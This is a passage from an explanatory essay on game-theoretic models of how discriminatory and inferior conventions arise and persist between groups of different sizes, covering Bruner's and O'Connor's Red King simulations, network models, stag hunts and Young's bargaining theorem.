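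Every meeting between a Blue and a Green counts once for each group. If 90 Blues and 10 Greens have 90 such meetings, each Green has nine on average and each Blue has one. If they have only 45, the averages are 4.5 and 0.5. The ratio stays at nine to one however separated the groups are, as long as they sometimes meet and everyone has the same total number of meetings.

Separation does change the minority's average payoff. In the population with 10 per cent Greens, a Green who gets 4 from meeting a Blue and 5 from meeting a Green averages 4.1 when meetings are random. With e = 0.5, less than half of a Green's meetings are with Blues, and the average rises to 4.55. When the convention favours the minority, separation lowers its average payoff, because its members get more from meeting the majority than from meeting each other.

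### Mistaking one group for the other

To test how reliably people have to recognise each other's groups, Bruner let each person identify a partner's group correctly with probability r. With a 25 per cent minority, he found that the minority was still at a disadvantage as long as r was above 0.95. Below that, the equal split became overwhelmingly likely. (He counted the effect as present if the convention that disadvantages the minority was more likely than it is between equal groups who make no mistakes.)

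He does not derive the threshold, but checking whether the majority would keep to the convention shows where it comes from. Suppose that members of each group demand 5 from one another, that the majority demands 6 from the minority, that the minority demands 4 from the majority, and that everyone identifies a partner's group correctly 90 per cent of the time. In 1,000 meetings, a majority member meets 250 people from the minority and recognises 225 of them. He also mistakes 75 of his own group for minority members. If he demands 6 from all 300, he succeeds only with the minority members who have also identified him correctly, about 202 of them, and receives around 1,215 units. If he demands 5, he succeeds with all 225 minority members and most of the 75 others, and receives about 1,460. He does better by demanding 5, so the unequal convention breaks down.

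Repeating this for any minority share s shows that the majority gains from demanding 6 only if

r > 5/(5 + s)

For a 25 per cent minority, the threshold is 0.952, almost exactly where the results of Bruner's simulations changed. It is 0.98 for a 10 per cent minority and 0.998 for a 1 per cent minority. Mistakes matter more when the minority is smaller, because a larger share of the people a majority member takes for outsiders actually belong to his own group. Recognition must therefore be most reliable under the conditions where group size affects learning most.

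Bruner concludes that the effect is especially likely where race or gender defines the groups, because people usually identify a person's race or gender correctly. That seems reasonable for many face-to-face interactions, but less convincing for groups that people recognise by accent, surname or religion, particularly if the group is very small.

People who can recognise a group may also stop paying attention to it altogether when they have something else to go by. In his dissertation, *Diversity and Cooperation* (2014), Bruner considered people who carry a fixed racial marker but can also send a signal that they are free to change. They tended to base their behaviour on the changeable signal, which led to high levels of cooperation.

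### Learning rules without the effect

Bruner found no cultural Red King effect under the best-response dynamics, one of the best-known alternatives to the replicator dynamics. Under these dynamics, a fraction of each group looks at what everyone did in the last period and switches to whatever would have earned the highest payoff.

A best response depends only on which strategy has the higher payoff, not on the size of the difference. In the population with 10 per cent Greens, a Blue who could gain 0.1 units by changing a demand towards Greens switches just as surely as a Green who could gain 0.9. If a tenth of each group revises its behaviour in every period, Blues and Greens therefore adapt to each other at the same rate. Bruner adds that this result depends on choosing the same fraction from both groups. If the same number of people revised in each group, say ten, they would make up a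 larger part of the minority, and the minority would again learn faster.

He also found the effect under three other standard rules: the logit, Brown–von Neumann–Nash and Smith dynamics. Under all of them, how fast a strategy spreads depends on how well it does compared with others, so the minority's small weight in the majority's payoffs slows the majority down.

Whether the effect should occur among real people therefore depends on how they learn. Someone who copies colleagues because they are doing well overall will pick up their habits towards a small minority almost by accident, since those habits contribute little to their success. This kind of learning fits the replicator dynamics. Someone who tracks results separately for each kind of deal would notice a bad result with the minority however rare such deals were, so the argument from diluted payoffs would no longer apply. But that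 person would still have fewer deals with the minority to learn from, which could also produce a difference in learning speed. O'Connor's later simulations use this second mechanism, which works through individual memory.

### A minority that gets its way

Suppose that in the coffeehouse and teahouse game, the minority prefers the coffeehouse and the majority prefers the teahouse. Each person can again choose according to the partner's group, so a member of the majority may go to the teahouse with another member and to the coffeehouse with someone from the minority. Bruner found that when the groups were the same size, the two meeting places were equally likely to become the convention between them. When the minority made up 5 per cent of the population, the coffeehouse became the convention in more than 64 per cent of runs.

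This is Bergstrom and Lachmann's game with k = 0. In that game, an extremely fast population gets its preferred arrangement from 67 per cent of starting points. Bruner's figure for a 5 per cent minority is just below that limit.

Unlike a demand of 4 in the bargaining game, going to the teahouse is risky, so members of the minority have no reason to go there unless more than two thirds of the majority does. If 60 per cent of the majority goes to the teahouse, a minority member can still expect 0.8 units from the coffeehouse (2 units in 40 per cent of meetings) and only 0.6 from the teahouse.

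If 70 per cent of the majority goes to the teahouse, the comparison reverses, and the minority quickly learns to go there too. A small group that joins a workplace with a firmly established habit would be in this position from its first day, and would adapt to the habit before its own preferences affected the majority.

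## O'Connor's simulations: memory, risk aversion and existing norms

Bruner's populations are infinitely large and usually learn by imitation, whereas O'Connor simulates 10, 20 or 100 individuals who learn only from demands they have encountered themselves. She took the framework from Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and H. Peyton Young, who had used it to study how discriminatory conventions arise, and added groups of different sizes.

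### One round of the model

For example, in a population of 18 Blues and 2 Greens, two people drawn at random play the 4–5–6 bargaining game each round. Everyone keeps two lists, one of the last m demands they met from Blues and one of the last m they met from Greens. A person who meets a Blue makes the demand that would have earned the most against the demands on their Blue list, or picks a demand at random if that list is empty. The same rule applies to Greens and the Green list. After each round, both people add the other's demand to the appropriate list.

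Suppose m is 10 and a Green has met five Blues, who demanded 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Against them, a demand of 4 would have succeeded every time, a demand of 5 three times, for an average of 3, and a demand of 6 once, for an average of 1.2. The Green therefore demands 4 from the next Blue. If this Blue has never met a Green before, his Green list now contains a single 4, and he will demand 6 from the next Green he meets.

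Nobody in this model copies anyone else, which O'Connor counts as an advantage over the imitation models.

### Why best responses produce the effect here

Bruner found no effect under the best-response dynamics, in which people know what the whole other group did in the last period, so Blues and Greens are equally well informed. In O'Connor's simulations, individuals learn what the other group does only by meeting its members one at a time.

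Every meeting between a Blue and a Green adds one entry to a Blue's list and one to a Green's, but the Blues' entries are spread over 18 people and the Greens' over two. After 20 such meetings, which take a little over a hundred rounds, the Greens have met ten Blues each on average, enough to fill their lists. The average Blue has met about one Green, and about a third of the Blues have met none. By then the Greens are responding to a fair sample of Blue behaviour, while most Blues still choose at random or based on a single encounter.

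Bruner noted an exception in which equal numbers of people from each group revise their behaviour. O'Connor's model comes close to it, because exactly one person from each group learns from each meeting between the groups.

### What the low demand is worth

O'Connor varied the Low demand from 1 to 4.5, with High making up the rest of the 10 units. She also varied memory length from 2 to 20 entries and the majority's share of the population from 50 to 90 per cent. The first three payoff columns in the table are simple averages against people who choose evenly among the three demands, as everyone does on a first meeting. The last column gives the result of her simulations.

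| Low demand | Payoff of Low | Payoff of Medium | Payoff of High | Effect in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 3.00 | Weak Red Queen |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.67 | Weak Red Queen |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 | Red King |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 | Red King |
| 4.5 | 4.50 | 3.33 | 1.83 | Red King |

The Red King effect appears where demanding Low earns more than demanding High against an evenly mixed group. The two payoffs are equal when the value of Low is 2.5, which lies between the values at which O'Connor saw the effect change direction. She also found that the effect was stronger when Low was higher.

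The Red Queen effect is weaker because High is never the best demand on average. When Low is 1 or 2, Medium (5) earns the most, so a fast-learning minority often learns to demand it and the majority follows. At Low = 2, the equal split was the most likely outcome for every group size. A small minority got High somewhat more often than a large one, but the effect was much smaller than the Red King effect in otherwise similar simulations.

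At Low = 4.5, O'Connor found cases in which the majority was almost certain to get High. Under the replicator dynamics, the majority's chance of getting High is only 80 per cent for demands of 4.5, 5 and 5.5, however small the minority. This figure comes from the same limiting calculation that gave 62 per cent for the 4–5–6 game.

The difference probably comes in large part from the starting points. Bruner drew the initial mixture of demands at random, so in some runs hardly anyone in the majority demands High at first, and the minority has no reason to settle for Low. In O'Connor's model, each person draws a first demand at random. Among 18 people, roughly a third will usually make each demand, so nearly every run begins close to the even mixture, against which Low is clearly the best demand. The outcome can therefore be nearly certain in O'Connor's model, but not in an average over all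 of Bruner's starting mixtures.

The figure for this game in the first published version was wrong. O'Connor explains in a correction that two of her figures showed a game with demands of 4.5, 5 and 6.5 instead of 4.5, 5 and 5.5. She replaced both figures, and her main results did not change. In July 2019 she dropped from the text the smaller claims that equal splits become only slightly rarer as the majority grows and that risk aversion makes the effect stronger in this game.

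In most of O'Connor's simulations people made no mistakes, so a population that reached a convention stayed there. She also ran simulations in which people deviated from their best response with a probability of 10 per cent, and measured how much time populations spent near each convention. The pattern was very similar, with the majority spending more time demanding High when Low was valuable and less when it was not.

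### Nine possible demands

The three-demand game leaves out most of the ways to divide 10 units, so O'Connor also let players demand any whole number from 1 to 9. This produced a small Red Queen effect. She explains that higher demands do better at the start when there are more demands to choose from, and that the minority moves towards them first.

The case of a person with two memories shows why. In the 4–5–6 game, the best response to two randomly chosen demands averages about 4.6, which is below the equal share. With nine possible demands, it averages about 5.6, because many opponents ask for only 1, 2 or 3 units and a high demand is more likely to succeed. Someone who remembers demands of 2 and 7, for example, could get 3 units from each partner, for a total of 6, or 8 units from one of them. The three-demand games with Low at 4 or 4.5 exclude opponents who ask for so little, which makes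 high demands riskier.

### Risk aversion

All the calculations so far assume that 8 units are worth four times as much to a person as 2. Economists commonly assume instead that people are risk-averse. Each additional unit then adds less to a person's satisfaction, or utility, than the one before, so a safe small amount can be preferable to a gamble with a higher average. O'Connor represents this with the function

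u(x) = 3 ln(x + 1)

where x is the number of units received. She calls the choice somewhat arbitrary, and expects other functions with the same general shape to have a similar effect.

At Low = 2, the three demands are 2, 5 and 8, with utilities of 3.30, 5.38 and 6.59. Low brings a quarter as many units as High but exactly half as much utility. With risk aversion, a demand of 8 therefore has to succeed more than half the time to be better than a demand of 2, compared with more than a quarter of the time without it.

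Suppose a Green remembers one Blue who demanded 5 and one who demanded 8. A demand of 5 would have succeeded once and averaged 2.5 units, so a risk-neutral Green chooses it over the safe 2. A risk-averse Green demands 2, because the safe 2 units have a utility of 3.30 and the gamble has an average utility of only 2.69.

With these utilities, the limiting calculation for the 2–5–8 game changes as follows:

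| Minority | Settles for Low | Both settle on Medium | Gets High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Risk-averse | 36% | 51% | 13% |

The equal split is about as likely as before, but the minority now gets Low almost three times as often as High. O'Connor found the same reversal in her simulations, where making people risk-averse turned the Red Queen effects at Low = 2 and in the game with nine demands into Red King effects.

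Both groups in these simulations have the same attitude to risk, but it matters more for the minority because they have to respond first, while the majority's behaviour is still unpredictable and a safe demand is most attractive. O'Connor notes that if people were risk-seeking, minorities would be more likely to learn high demands quickly and benefit from their speed.

She also considers which groups are likely to be risk-averse. She cites an empirical study by Luigi Guiso and Monica Paiella, which found less risk aversion among people who had more assets or faced fewer future risks. A poor minority should then lose more from the cultural Red King effect than a wealthy one. The effect would therefore be one way that existing poverty leads to worse bargains, although O'Connor infers this from the two results together and did not simulate groups with different attitudes to risk.

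### Suspicion of strangers

Psychologists have found that people favour their own group even when a coin toss decides who belongs to it. To represent this, O'Connor changed only what people do when they first meet someone from the other group. With probability α they demand High, and otherwise they choose at random as before. After that meeting, they respond to their memories as usual.

With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90 per cent, the majority got High in 20 per cent of runs when α was zero. As α increased, this rose to about 85 per cent. At Low = 2, the weak Red Queen effect turned into a Red King effect. Equal splits generally became rarer.

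Both groups are equally suspicious, but only the majority benefits. Its suspicion lasts longer because it takes much longer for all its members to gain experience of the minority. In the extreme case, every first demand is 7. When one of the two Greens first meets a Blue, both demand 7 and get nothing. Each now remembers a single 7 and will demand 3 next time. But each Green makes only one first demand, so at most two Blues ever face one. Most of the other Blues have their first meeting with a Green who already demands 3, and they learn that demanding 7 works. The Greens keep meeting new Blues who open with 7.

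### Norms from outside

People who join a workplace already have expectations about who gets more. O'Connor mentions black academics entering traditionally white fields and women entering law, where the newcomers were few and already faced discrimination elsewhere. In nursing, she adds, the minority was not the disadvantaged group. In this version of the simulations, when people first meet the other group, majority members demand High and minority members demand Low with probability β. Otherwise they choose at random.

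As β rises, the cultural Red King effect becomes stronger at Low = 3, and the Red Queen effect at Low = 2 turns into a Red King effect. O'Connor suggests this happens because minority members adapt quickly to the discrimination they meet, whereas a less reactive group might have held out until the majority learned to behave fairly.

This is weaker evidence for an effect of group size than the result for suspicion. In that case everyone starts with the same rule, so the majority's advantage must come from its size, whereas here the starting rule favours the majority. If β were 1, every majority member would open with High and every minority member with Low, so the unequal convention would be in place from the first meeting, even between groups of equal size. Separating the effect of size from that of the starting rule would require comparing small minorities with equal-sized groups at the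 same value of β, but O'Connor's published figures for this version keep the majority at 90 per cent.

### Fixed networks

In the models so far, anyone can meet anyone, but most people deal repeatedly with the same partners. Rubin and O'Connor (2018), in *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, placed 20 to 100 people on networks whose links stand for joint work. In every round, people play the demand game with everyone they are linked to, using one demand for their own group and another for the other group. Each person then has a 10 per cent chance of switching to the demands that would have earned them the most in that round.

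In these networks, the equal split was the most common convention between the groups. But when the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6, the majority was more likely to demand 6 from a small minority than from a large one. Berz (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Assessment of Anti-Discrimination Measures in Scientific Collaboration*, rebuilt the model in different software and found the same pattern.

Rubin and O'Connor explain it with an example of ten majority members, five minority members and ten links between the groups, so majority members average one link each and minority members average two. With one partner, the best response is to demand whatever that partner leaves over, so each demand initially has a 1/3 probability of being best. With two partners, 4 is the best response if at least one of them demands 6, which has a probability of 5/9. A demand of 6 is best only if both partners demand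 4, which has a probability of 1/9.

The same method works when a minority member has four links. This is the average number if each majority member has one link and the majority is four times as large as the minority.

| Links to the other group | 4 is best | 5 is best | 6 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| 4 | 75% | 19% | 6% |

The more partners a person has, the more likely at least one of them demands 6, and one such partner is often enough to make 4 the best demand. Minority members are at a disadvantage because each member's single demand has to suit more people from the other group. Rubin and O'Connor point out that faster learning isn't the cause, since everyone revises equally often and knows exactly what their partners did.

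The distinction also matters for O'Connor's memory model. A Green who remembers four demands is in the same position as someone with four links, and is more likely to settle for 4 than a Blue who remembers one. Minority members in that model both learn sooner and respond to a larger sample, and O'Connor's results don't show how much each contributes. But more information can be an advantage. In models by Young and Edoardo Gallo, where errors decide the long-run outcome, the group with longer memories or more connections does better.

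On networks, Rubin and O'Connor found no Red Queen effect. With demands of 1, 5 and 9, the probability that 9 is the best demand is 1/3 for both a minority member with two links and a majority member with one. The minority member's most likely best demand is 5, with a probability of 5/9, and the majority then tends to learn to demand 5 as well. Rubin and O'Connor also found that a preference for links within one's own group did not change which group was more likely to discriminate.

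In another version, people could also replace their partners. Majority members were again more likely to demand 6 when the minority was small, but the groups no longer settled on a uniform convention. People tended to drop partners who demanded 6 and keep those who demanded 5. A majority member who had lost all links to the minority stopped revising their demand for minority partners, and would still have demanded 6 if they had interacted with one again.

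### First moves in the hawk–dove game

Amadae and Watts moved the memory model to a game in which conflict can harm both players. Two people compete for 10 units. If both play Dove, they get 5 each. A Hawk takes all 10 from a Dove. If both play Hawk, they fight, and each gets (10 − C)/2, where C is the cost of the conflict. Each loses 45 units when C = 100 and about half a unit when C = 11.11.

Playing Hawk is the better choice when the share of Hawks among one's opponents is below 10/C. This threshold is 10 per cent at the highest value of C and 90 per cent at the lowest. In the main experiment, each of 200 people started as a Hawk with a probability equal to the threshold. The majority was more likely to become the Hawks when C was high, and the minority when C was low. At C = 20, where the threshold is one half, neither group had an advantage. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, the advantage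 also switches from one population to the other where the threshold, x*, is one half.

Amadae and Watts then kept the game and the group sizes the same and changed only the first moves:

- When everyone opened with Hawk, the majority had the advantage at every cost except the lowest.
- When everyone opened with Dove, the minority had the advantage at every cost except the highest.
- When everyone expected half of the other group to play Hawk and chose the best response to that expectation, the main result was reversed at most costs.

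In the last reversal, conflict is costly and people expect as many Hawks as Doves, so it makes sense for them to start by playing Dove. The minority is the first to discover that the other side is playing Dove, and it learns to play Hawk.

O'Connor anticipated this problem. Axtell, Epstein and Young filled their agents' memories with random demands at the start. In the 4–5–6 game, most agents would then open with 4, since it is usually the best response to a random list. A fast-learning minority would adapt to these modest demands and probably end up with 6. To avoid this bias, O'Connor started all agents with empty memories. Amadae and Watts inspected her program and report that it spreads first demands evenly across the three options. This is a reasonable neutral assumption, but people who thought carefully before their first meeting and expected nothing in particular from the other side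 would not behave that way.

Amadae and Watts's results again resembled those of their main experiment when averaged over all combinations of first moves. They also found that either group, whatever its size, could improve its chances by opening more aggressively, and that the majority tended to gain more if both groups did so to the same degree.

### How much the agreement between models is worth

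O'Connor describes her approach as a "throw-everything-at-it" test of robustness. Her simulations use small populations instead of infinite ones, chance encounters instead of fixed equations, and best responses to memory instead of imitation. The minority still tends to lose when Low is 3 or more. This is good evidence that the effect is not an artefact of the replicator equation. In particular, it answers the worry that the effect would not occur among people who choose best responses.

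The agreement among the three modifications adds little independent support, because they all push the fast learner towards Low, and the model already implied that a fast learner who starts by choosing Low will tend to end up with less. Risk aversion makes Low more attractive compared with the other demands. Suspicion and inherited norms make the majority open with High more often, which pushes a minority that responds to it towards Low. If O'Connor had assumed that people are generous to strangers at first, the minority would have had the advantage by the same reasoning, as it did in Amadae and Watts's runs that opened with Dove.

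The modifications provide a list of conditions that one could look for in real groups. Risk aversion is the most persuasive of them, because it is common and O'Connor applies it equally to both sides. The assumption about suspicion is less convincing, because favouring one's own group does not necessarily mean demanding more from outsiders, especially when the demand may leave both sides with nothing.

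Critics also doubt that agreement among models can show how plausible the effect is in the real world. In their review of *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead argue that O'Connor would have to show that the games and payoffs resemble those of actual populations. In *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, Feiten (2023) argues that none of the main defences of these models gives them strong support, including the defence that they show how discrimination could arise.

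The last of these judgements seems too severe, since the simulations show that discrimination can arise among people with identical preferences and abilities. Watkins and Smead's demand is harder to meet. A study of a real workplace would need to find out both the payoffs and what people ask for when they first deal with the other group, because in the simulations changing either one can turn the minority's disadvantage into an advantage while the group sizes stay the same.

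## Why inferior conventions persist and what can change them

A convention persists because anyone who abandons it alone is immediately worse off, and benefits only if enough others abandon it too. This is true whether everyone or only one group would prefer another convention.

### The safe choice and the better one

In a stag hunt, switching to the better convention may benefit an individual only if most others have already switched. Suppose two hunters who both hunt stag get 4 each, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a hare hunter always gets 3. If a share p of the others hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4p on average, which is more than 3 only if p is above three quarters.

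Persuading half of a population of hare hunters to switch would therefore fail, because those who switched would average a payoff of 2 and go back to hunting hare. Under the replicator dynamics, three quarters of the starting points lead to the hare convention, although every hunter would prefer the stag convention.

Hare is the risk-dominant action in this game. In a game with two actions and the same payoffs for both players, the risk-dominant action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag yields 2 on average and hare yields 3. In the earlier version of the game, where hunting stag together yields 2 and hunting hare yields 1, the two actions tie. In both versions, each hunter gains one unit if everyone switches from hare to stag, but a hunter who switches alone now loses 3 units instead of 1.

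People also make mistakes, which can move a population from one convention to another. Suppose ten hunters choose each day between stag and hare. Each makes the choice that would have been best against the others' choices the day before, but has a 10 per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. If everyone hunts stag, hare becomes the better choice for the rest after at least three simultaneous errors, which happen about once in 14 days. Moving from hare to stag takes at least eight simultaneous errors, which happen about once in 7,300 years.

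The hare convention therefore lasts about 190,000 times as long as the stag convention. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the stag convention lasts 24 years on average, and the hare convention lasts 26 billion times as long. As errors become rarer still, the share of time that the population spends hunting hare approaches 100 per cent. Such a convention is called stochastically stable. O'Connor explains that in some games several conventions are stochastically stable, and the population divides nearly all its time among them.

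A determined group can deliberately shift a population to a new convention, as errors can by accident. If seven of ten hunters went after stag every day, whatever the others did, stag would become the better choice for the remaining three. The group can be smaller when the new convention is less risky. Committed minorities have overturned conventions among AI language-model agents.

### How fast people learn about the payoffs

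Unlike the hunters, who know what a stag is worth, people often have to learn how good the alternative is while also guessing what others will do. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) shows that how fast they learn can determine which convention they settle on.

In their model, a very large number of people repeatedly choose between a safe and a risky action. The safe action pays a fixed amount, say 1. The risky action pays θ plus the share of people who took it in the previous period. Nobody knows θ exactly, but everyone receives private, imprecise measurements of it. Depositors who leave their money in a bank are in a similar position, because their risk depends on the bank's finances and on how many others have withdrawn.

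Suppose θ is 0.4 and 75 per cent of people take the risky action at the start. The risky action pays 1.4 if everyone takes it, so everyone would prefer that convention to the safe one. But it pays 0.9 if only half take it, so the safe action is risk-dominant.

In each period, people take the risky action if their estimate of θ is above a cutoff. The cutoff starts at 0.25, because 0.25 plus the initial share of 0.75 equals the safe payoff. In the next period, someone whose estimate is exactly 0.25 thinks the others' estimates are equally likely to be above or below the cutoff, and so expects that only half of them took the risky action. That lowers the risky action's expected payoff to 0.75, so this person chooses the safe action and the cutoff rises. It keeps rising towards 0.5, the value of θ at which the two actions have equal payoffs when half the population takes the risky one.

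Each rise is smaller when people's estimates are more precise. Koh and colleagues measure precision as one divided by the variance of the estimates. If precision grows more slowly than the square of time, the cutoff reaches 0.5. It passes the true value of 0.4 on the way, so people abandon the better convention. If precision grows faster than that, the cutoff stops short of 0.5, and the risky action survives if the cutoff stops below 0.4.

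Learning counts as slow if people take one measurement per period, each as informative as the last, because precision then grows only in proportion to time. If people instead meet in random pairs every period and tell each other everything they know, their precision doubles each time, so learning is fast.

Fast learning isn't always better, because it tends to preserve the initial behaviour, good or bad. Slow learning leads to the risk-dominant action from any start. For example, if θ is 0.6 and only a quarter of people take the risky action at first, its initial payoff is 0.85. People who learn θ immediately will then stay with the safe action permanently, while slow learners will end up with the risky action and a payoff of 1.6.

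Koh and colleagues also find that the change can come with little warning. When people receive one very precise measurement per period, almost everyone may keep taking the old action for a long time and then switch at nearly the same moment. With imprecise measurements, the change is gradual. A long period without visible change is therefore weak evidence that a convention is secure.

These results are not a Red King effect, because everyone in the model has the same interests and learns about the value of an action at the same speed. The model concerns conventions that are inferior for everyone, and it gives no reason to expect slow learners to gain at the expense of fast ones.

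### When errors favour the equal split

Errors can also displace a convention that is inferior for only one group. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) modelled two equally large groups whose members demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a resource. Members respond to remembered demands as people do in O'Connor's simulations, but with a small probability they make a random demand instead.

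Axtell and colleagues report that the equal split, both between and within the groups, is the only stochastically stable outcome if memories are long and the population is large relative to memory length. The reason can be seen by counting the errors needed to change one person's best response, a calculation that is not in their paper. The table gives the share of a person's memories that errors must fill to change that response in three versions of the game with 10 units.

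| Possible demands | To upset the equal split | To upset the unequal split |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 20% | 17% |
| 3, 5, 7 | 40% | 29% |
| 2, 5, 8 | 60% | 25% |

In the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, which has the same proportions as theirs, a person at the equal split switches to demanding 3 only if more than 40 per cent of the demands they remember are for 7. At the unequal split, someone who usually gets 7 switches to demanding 5 if more than two sevenths (about 29 per cent) of the demands they remember are for 5. Once one person has switched, chance meetings can spread the new behaviour without further errors. If errors are rare, the unequal split therefore breaks down more often than the equal one.

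The difference is small in the game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, where two errors can be enough to upset either split if people remember ten demands. A tiny minority also ends up with less most often in this game, so errors do least to restore equality where the cultural Red King effect is strong.

### How long an unequal convention can last first

Stochastic stability describes what happens in the long run. In one run with 50 people in each group, Axtell and colleagues saw an unequal convention appear after about 225 periods, with each person bargaining about once per period. They did not measure how long such a convention lasts. Even with ten people in each group, a memory length of ten and an error rate of 10 per cent, it collapsed too rarely to study systematically.

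They did measure how long a different kind of change takes, in a single population without labels. The population starts in what they call a fractious state, in which people demand either 30 or 70 per cent and often fail to agree, and it eventually reaches the equal split. With ten people and an error rate of 10 per cent, this took more than 100,000 periods on average when people remembered 13 demands and around a million when they remembered 18. The waiting time grew exponentially with memory length and with population size.

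No human society will have a million rounds of bargaining per person, as Axtell and colleagues acknowledge. They use the physics term "broken ergodicity" for a system that would visit every possible state given unlimited time but stays in one region for any realistic period. People living under an unequal split may therefore never see the equal one, even though it is stochastically stable.

Axtell and colleagues add that waiting times could be much shorter if people dealt mainly with their neighbours, because a local change involves only a few people. In the stag hunt, however, this speeds up only the move towards the safe convention, hunting hare. Suppose hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the neighbours on either side. A stag hunter with one neighbour of each kind averages 2, while a hare hunter gets 3. So if two adjacent hunters switch to hare, their neighbours follow one after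 another until the whole circle hunts hare. For the same reason, a cluster of stag hunters among hare hunters shrinks from its edges.

Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, disputes that unequal conventions arise by accident. In his version of the model, agents learn by keeping a running score for each of their own three demands, based on the profits it has brought them, rather than by remembering what others demanded. They choose demands with higher scores more often, so they experiment less when one demand has clearly done better than the others.

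With two labelled groups of 100 agents, Weisbuch found that a convention in which one group demands 70 and the other 30 is fully stable. But the groups never reached it from unbiased random starting scores, only from scores already biased towards inequality. He concludes that learning of this kind reinforces and preserves discrimination that began elsewhere, for example through war or invasion. He also found no fractious state, in which individuals keep switching between high and low demands, and suspects that the constant error rate in the original model produces that state.

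Weisbuch changed the learning rule, so his results do not refute the earlier simulations. In O'Connor's model, small groups with no memories and no bias in their first demands often reach unequal conventions. Whether inequality can begin by chance depends on how people learn and how many of them there are. Inequality persists in both the earlier simulations and Weisbuch's model, but in his the unequal convention is permanent.

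### Demanding more together

A disadvantaged group could change a convention by agreement as well as by accident, and both are easier for a small group because fewer members have to change their demands. Suppose that 10 Greens get 3 and 90 Blues get 7 when they meet, and that Blues can see what the Greens as a whole are demanding. If three Greens insist on 5, Blues do slightly better by demanding 5 as well. With random errors at a rate of 5 per cent, three or more Greens would demand 5 at the same time in at most about 1 per cent of periods. A disadvantaged group of 90 would need 26 members to do so, and the chance of that happening by error is less than one in a trillion.

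But a Green who insists on 5 instead of accepting 3 loses 3 units in every meeting with a Blue who still demands 7, and gains only 2 per meeting once the Blues accept an equal split. To break even, that Green needs the equal split to last at least one and a half times as long as the refusal. Greens who keep accepting 3 in the meantime also benefit from the equal split without having lost anything to bring it about.

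The difference in group size works against the Greens here too. About nine tenths of their meetings are with Blues, so each Green who refuses loses an average of 2.7 units per meeting. If only three Greens refuse, a Blue who switches from 7 to 5 gains 0.1 units per meeting with a Green, or 0.01 averaged over all meetings, since only a tenth are with Greens. If Blues copy whoever is doing well overall, they will hardly notice. When all ten Greens refuse, the average gain from switching is 0.5 units, fifty times as much. A complete refusal should therefore end much sooner, although the Blues' slow learning, which helped them gain their advantage, still helps protect it.

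### Why longer memories help

Axtell, Epstein and Young gave both groups equally long memories. In Young's earlier 1993 model, as O'Connor describes it, people respond to a sample of the other side's past demands, and one side may have access to more of this history. Young proved that the side with the shorter memory gets less at the stochastically stable split.

Longer memories help because each mistaken demand makes up a smaller share of what a person remembers. Suppose people on side A remember 60 demands, people on side B remember 40, and the two sides divide 10 units in whole numbers. Each side sometimes asks for one unit too many by mistake. The table shows how many of these mistakes a person's memory can hold before accepting one unit less becomes the better choice.

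| A gets – B gets | Limit for A | Limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 5–5 | 12 | 8 |
| 6–4 | 10 | 10 |
| 7–3 | 8.6 | 13.3 |

At the equal split, either side gives in once a fifth of the demands it remembers are excessive. B has a shorter memory, so for B that is only 8 demands, which makes B more likely to concede. After conceding, B has less to lose by holding out, so the next concession takes more errors. At 6–4, both sides concede after the same number of errors, and no other split can withstand as many.

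The general result is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution. As the possible demands become finer, the stable split approaches the one that maximises

u(x)ᵃ × v(1 − x)ᵇ

where x is A's share, u and v are the two sides' utility functions, and a and b are their memory lengths. If every extra unit is worth the same to both sides, they share the resource in proportion to their memories, here 60 to 40. If one side is more risk-averse, it gets less.

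When members of a group have memories of different lengths, the shortest one determines the group's weight. If a single person on side A remembers only 20 demands, side A's weight falls from 60 to 20 and its share from 60 per cent to a third. That person is the first to give in to a run of errors, and the other side then learns to demand more from everyone on side A.

O'Connor considers Young's theorem related to the cultural Red King effect because the more reactive side again does worse. She suggests that a group's memory may depend on its access to education and records, or to clubs where members exchange information. At the start of her own simulations, though, remembering more past demands can make people more likely to settle for a low demand, but once a convention exists, it makes an occasional high demand easier to ignore.

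Group size doesn't appear in Young's formula. If everyone remembers the same number of demands, minority and majority members can withstand the same number of errors. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a minority to do worse in the very long run. It applies only when errors are extremely rare, so it doesn't contradict O'Connor's finding that, with an error rate of 10 per cent, the majority still spends more time demanding High when Low is valuable.

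In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) asked whether bargainers do better by anticipating the other side's next move and responding to it. They found that bargainers sometimes do, but that the outcome is still the Nash solution if everyone has the same information.

The long-run result is more sensitive to the kind of errors that people make. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* compares four cases in a related model. Errors may be equally likely regardless of how much payoff people lose by making them, or rarer when the loss is larger. People may also err in any direction, or only by asking for something better for themselves. Each combination leads to a different formula for the long-run division. Predicting which convention will last longest therefore requires knowing how people depart from conventions as well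 as how often.

### Information from other members of the group

In *Bargaining and social structure* (Gallo, 2011), people get their information from a network instead of a common history. Buyers learn about past deals from other buyers, and sellers from other sellers. The number of deals a person hears about before bargaining varies by chance, but its average depends on the number and strength of that person's links.

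Gallo proves that, as errors become rare, the groups settle on the same weighted Nash solution, with weights that depend on the least connected members. A group does better if it has more links or distributes them more evenly. Suppose that six buyers have six equally strong links. If they form a ring, each buyer has two sources. If instead one buyer is linked to all five others and the sixth link joins two of those five, three buyers have only one source each. Not counting deals they remember themselves, everyone in the ring hears about at least twice as many deals as these three do, so the ring is in a stronger position. Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, later tested such predictions in a laboratory.

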